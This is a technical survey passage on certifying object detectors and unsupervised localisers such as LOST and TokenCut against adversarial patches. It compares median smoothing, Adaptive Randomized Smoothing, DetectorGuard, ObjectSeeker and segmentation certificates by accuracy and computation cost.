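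Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 MS-COCO images with the detector YOLOv3, counting a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box exceeded 0.5. Average precision was 48.66% without smoothing and 32.04% with it, and the certified average precision was 4.18%. Without a network that removed most of the noise before detection, the smoothed precision was only 9.49% and the certified precision 0.44%. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered recall by only 1.1%, so they concluded that the certificate is quite loose. However, the attack ran for only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies.

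A label-free localiser would avoid one source of these losses. A detector returns a varying number of boxes in no fixed order, so Chiang and colleagues had to sort and group them before taking medians. LOST and TokenCut return exactly one box, which makes this step unnecessary. However, the method would be too slow, because it ran the detector on 2,000 noisy copies of each image. At the speeds reported earlier, processing that many copies would take about 31 seconds per image with LOST and about 83 minutes with TokenCut. Even a localiser that needed only one pass per copy would require three times as many passes as the worst case of double-masking on the full image.

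The survey of certified detection in *LipSSD* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to bound the lowest intersection over union that a single-object detector can reach under attack. For a crop, coverage would be the useful quantity to bound.

Chiang and colleagues suggest extending median smoothing to patches by using the voting method behind Smoothed ViT. Smoothed ViT uses 224 vertical strips, each 19 pixels wide, and a 32-pixel patch can touch at most 50 of them. If a localiser predicted the object's left edge from each strip, the median would be the 112th value in order, and the patch could move it no further than the 62nd or 162nd value. This bound needs no random noise, but the localiser would have to find the object from these narrow strips. The strips could be widened to at most 80 pixels, because beyond that the patch could touch half of them and the bound would no longer hold.

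### One certificate for finding and classifying

Adaptive Randomized Smoothing avoids certifying the box at all. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, who are not the group behind CertMask, certify the final label of a system that first finds a region and then classifies it:

1. The system adds noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the image, and a network computes a mask from the noisy result.
2. It multiplies the original image by the mask and adds fresh noise, whose strength depends on a second value, σ₂, and on how much of the image the mask keeps.
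3. A classifier labels a weighted average of the two noisy images.
4. It repeats this with new noise and outputs the most frequent label.

If p₊ is a lower limit on the probability of the winning label and p₋ an upper limit on that of any other, no perturbation changes the answer as long as each pixel value changes by at most

(Φ⁻¹(p₊) − Φ⁻¹(p₋)) / (2√(d(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)))

where d is the number of values in the image. The proof comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy output can reveal about its input. The first step leaks a limited amount of information about the attacker's change, the second leaks some more, and the theory adds the two amounts together. Lyu and colleagues prove this for any function that computes the mask from the noisy image. In principle, LOST or TokenCut could be that function, and nobody would have to prove anything about their boxes.

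The mask improves the result because the more of the image it removes, the weaker the noise in the second step can be. Suppose a system without a mask needs noise of 0.5. If the builder sets σ₁ to 1, σ₂ must be 0.577 for the same certificate. With a mask that keeps 30% of the pixels, the noise in the second step falls to about 0.32. The classifier gets a clearer image, but the localiser has to find the object under noise as strong as the entire brightness range.

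Lyu and colleagues trained their mask network together with the classifier, using labels. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was up to 1.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary smoothing. On a test based on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points. The certified perturbations are tiny on large images. For a 224 by 224 colour image, with total noise equivalent to 0.5 and a 99% probability for the winning label, the formula allows changes of about three quarters of a brightness level. The certificate therefore gives no useful protection against patches.

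### DetectorGuard's alarm

In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) accept that a patch may hide an object from a detector, and add an alarm for when this happens. They run an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates whether any object is present at each location (objectness).

The second network is BagNet-33, in which each feature depends on an area of only 33 by 33 pixels. With features 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 8 by 8 of the 48 by 48 features in a 416-pixel image. In a vision transformer, self-attention can let the patch affect every feature.

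DetectorGuard classifies small windows of these features and marks the locations with strong evidence for any object. It sets negative evidence to zero, so a patch can remove evidence from the features it reaches but can't cancel evidence elsewhere. The system then erases all marks inside the detector's boxes. It raises an alarm if the remaining marks form a large cluster, and otherwise outputs the boxes. A box without marks does not cause an alarm, so the objectness network can miss objects without making the system worse on clean images.

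To certify an object, the tester checks that the system detects it on the clean image. For each possible patch position, the tester then zeroes the evidence from every feature the patch can reach. Xiang and Mittal prove that if the marks left on the object still form a cluster every time, the system will detect at least part of the object or raise an alarm, whatever the patch contains.

With YOLOv4 as the detector and 32-pixel patches, this held for 24.6% of the objects in PASCAL VOC when the patch was far away, 18.6% when it was close and 7.5% when it was on the object. On MS-COCO the figures were 10.1%, 6.5% and 1.9%. The system raised false alarms on 4.0% of clean VOC images. Its objectness network took 48.5 milliseconds per image, slightly less than the detector.

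The same alarm could check a localiser. If an attack moved LOST's box onto a decoy, the object's marks would remain outside the box. But an attack that enlarged the box to the whole image would erase all marks and raise no alarm. A box that cut off half the object might leave too few marks to form a cluster. Photographs with two separate objects would often cause false alarms, because LOST returns only one box. Xiang and Mittal trained the objectness network on labelled boxes, so the complete system would no longer be label-free.

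They also suggest passing each detected box to a robust image classifier when the label matters, which they say reduces the problem to robust classification. But their guarantee covers only part of the object, so the classifier would have to be right for every box that touches the object without causing an alarm.

### ObjectSeeker's masks

DetectorGuard's low certified figures led to a different design. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removes the patch without knowing its size, shape or position. It draws k vertical and k horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, masking one side and then the other. A line that does not cross the patch produces one copy without any of the attacker's pixels. The default of k = 30 gives 120 masked copies.

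The same object can appear in many of these copies, so ObjectSeeker has to combine the boxes. It drops a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of it lies inside a box from the unmasked image, then merges any remaining boxes that overlap into their union. The attacker can influence the boxes from the unmasked image and some of the copies, but not those from copies without the patch. A box from a copy without the patch either remains, possibly as part of a larger union, or is dropped because a box from the unmasked image covers more than 60% of it.

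Suppose a copy without the patch gives a box of 100 by 123 pixels that lies entirely on the 123 by 123 object. If ObjectSeeker drops this box, the one that replaces it covers at least 60% of it, and therefore at least 0.6 × 12,300 / 15,129, or 49%, of the object. If the dropped box also contained background, the guarantee would be lower, because some of that 60% could be background.

The table gives results on PASCAL VOC with the detector YOLOR and a square patch covering 1% of the image. Both versions ignore class labels, and an object counts as certified if the system is guaranteed to find at least part of it. DetectorGuard can also meet this condition by raising an alarm.

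| Defence | Clean average precision (%) | Certified, patch far away (%) | Certified, patch close (%) | Certified, patch on the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | – | – | – |
| DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| ObjectSeeker | 93.2 | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |

For patches away from the object, Xiang and colleagues could require the box to cover much more of the object before the certified share dropped noticeably. This is encouraging for a cropping defence, which mostly aims to remove background patches. Larger patches, up to 10% of the image, also made little difference when they did not touch the object.

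A localiser could borrow the method by running on every masked copy and cropping to the union of all the boxes. A patch could not then remove the boxes found in copies that mask it out. But LOST, unlike a detector, always returns a box, even when the visible half of the image is empty, so the union would soon include most of the background. The localiser would therefore need to test whether each copy contains an object. If it tests each copy separately, the patch can't affect the result for copies that mask it out.

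Computation is another obstacle. In the running example, cropping saved passes in the first round only if the localiser took fewer than 27. Six lines in each direction would take 25 passes, including one for the unmasked image. Using fewer lines makes the masks coarser, though, and Xiang and colleagues certified fewer objects as they reduced the number of lines.

The attacker can also enlarge the union, so the label must be certified separately for every possible crop, up to the whole image. If the system rounded the union up to one of four nested squares (123, 163, 196 and 224 pixels wide), certification would require checking 45 + 136 + 325 + 666 = 1,172 pairs of masks. An image that fails certification on the full picture would fail here too, so this design could reduce average computation but could not certify more images than double-masking without a crop.

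A stronger result would also limit how far the box can grow. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) certifies the label of each pixel separately. One version divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes at least five masked copies, with each column visible in exactly one copy. An inpainting network fills in the missing columns, and a segmentation network labels every copy. A patch overlaps at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel, the patch leaves at least three votes unchanged, so the majority label cannot change.

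Yatsura and colleagues' certification method could be applied to FOUND, which labels each tile as object or background, to show which tiles' labels the attacker can't change. If the system drew its box around all object tiles instead of only the largest connected area, B(x) would always contain the certified object tiles and never extend past the smallest box around those tiles and the uncertified ones. Yatsura and colleagues certified 46% of pixels in the ADE20K scenes against a patch covering 0.5% of the image, so the attacker could still control many tiles. A single one near the border is enough to stretch the box. Certification took 1.2 hours for 2,000 images on five graphics cards, or about 11 seconds of one card's time per image.

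### Measures without a proof

Certifying the box will be impractical for many builders, who may instead try to make the localiser harder to move. They could train the encoder, the network that supplies the features, on attacked images so that its tokens stay close to their clean values. The obvious adaptive attack is PGD on the key vectors, with more steps than the training used. Another is a patch, if the training covered only small perturbations. Training with a ten-step attack takes roughly ten extra forward and backward passes per batch of images, but adds no computation at inference. The builder would have to measure coverage again afterwards, because the training may weaken the token similarities that LOST and TokenCut rely on. Using the learned tokens from *Robustness Tokens* takes much less computation, but an attacker can train similar ones.

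A certificate for the features could turn this into a guarantee. In the earlier example, object and background vectors were 120 degrees apart, and LOST connects two tokens once the angle between them falls to 90 degrees. If no attack could turn any key by more than 15 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with its clean value), LOST's graph could not gain a connection between object and background. An average similarity of 0.97 would not be enough, because a single token can become the seed. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) develops a certification method for deep features that could be a starting point. However, real images have pairs of tokens much closer to the threshold than those in the example.

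Running several localisers helps only if they fail on different images. An attack on DINO's features may move the boxes of LOST, TokenCut, FOUND and MOST together. Selective Search or a simple edge filter, which don't use those features, would be a better second localiser, though usually a less accurate one. If the defence crops to the union of the boxes, an attacker can enlarge the crop by moving one box, and if it crops to the intersection, moving one box can remove the object. Taking the median of each box edge over three localisers prevents a single bad box from pushing an edge past both of the others. An adaptive attack on the median adds the losses of two localisers to move both boxes to the same place. The total running time is the sum of the localisers' running times, and Selective Search is much slower than LOST.

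A wider margin works against attacks that move the box only slightly, but an attacker who knows the margin will aim for a larger shift. In the earlier example, the box moved 101 pixels both horizontally and vertically, from the top left corner to the bottom right, and a margin of 101 pixels would include the whole image. A smaller margin is still worth the extra masks it requires, because it helps with accidental errors on clean images.

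The builder can also fall back to the full image when two localisers disagree or an alarm goes off. This is less drastic than refusing to answer, which Xiang and Mittal consider acceptable where, for example, a car can hand control back to its driver. An adaptive attacker who wants to change the label moves both boxes together so that the localisers still agree, while one who wants to slow the system down makes them disagree.

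With one pass each for the localiser and the alarm, the first round takes 11 passes on a normal image and 38 after an alarm. If false alarms occurred on 4% of clean images, as DetectorGuard's did on PASCAL VOC, the average would be about 12 passes, compared with 36 for the full image alone. But the fallback creates a cascade like those that Mangal and colleagues broke. The certificate is sound only if the tester certifies the full image, with its 666 pairs, and every crop that the attacker can cause without setting off the alarm.

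Disagreement between the labels given to masked copies of the crop could serve as another alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing certified alarms cannot certify images whose masked copies receive different labels even without an attack. Such images may be more common after cropping, because each mask hides a larger part of the classifier's input. The paper's method, HiCert, extends certification to some of them. *MRCert* (2026) reports that masking-based alarms give no guarantee for individual images once the system is in use, and proposes certificates for images that may already contain a patch. Neither method covers a box that moves, so the tester would still have to establish which crops the attacker can cause.
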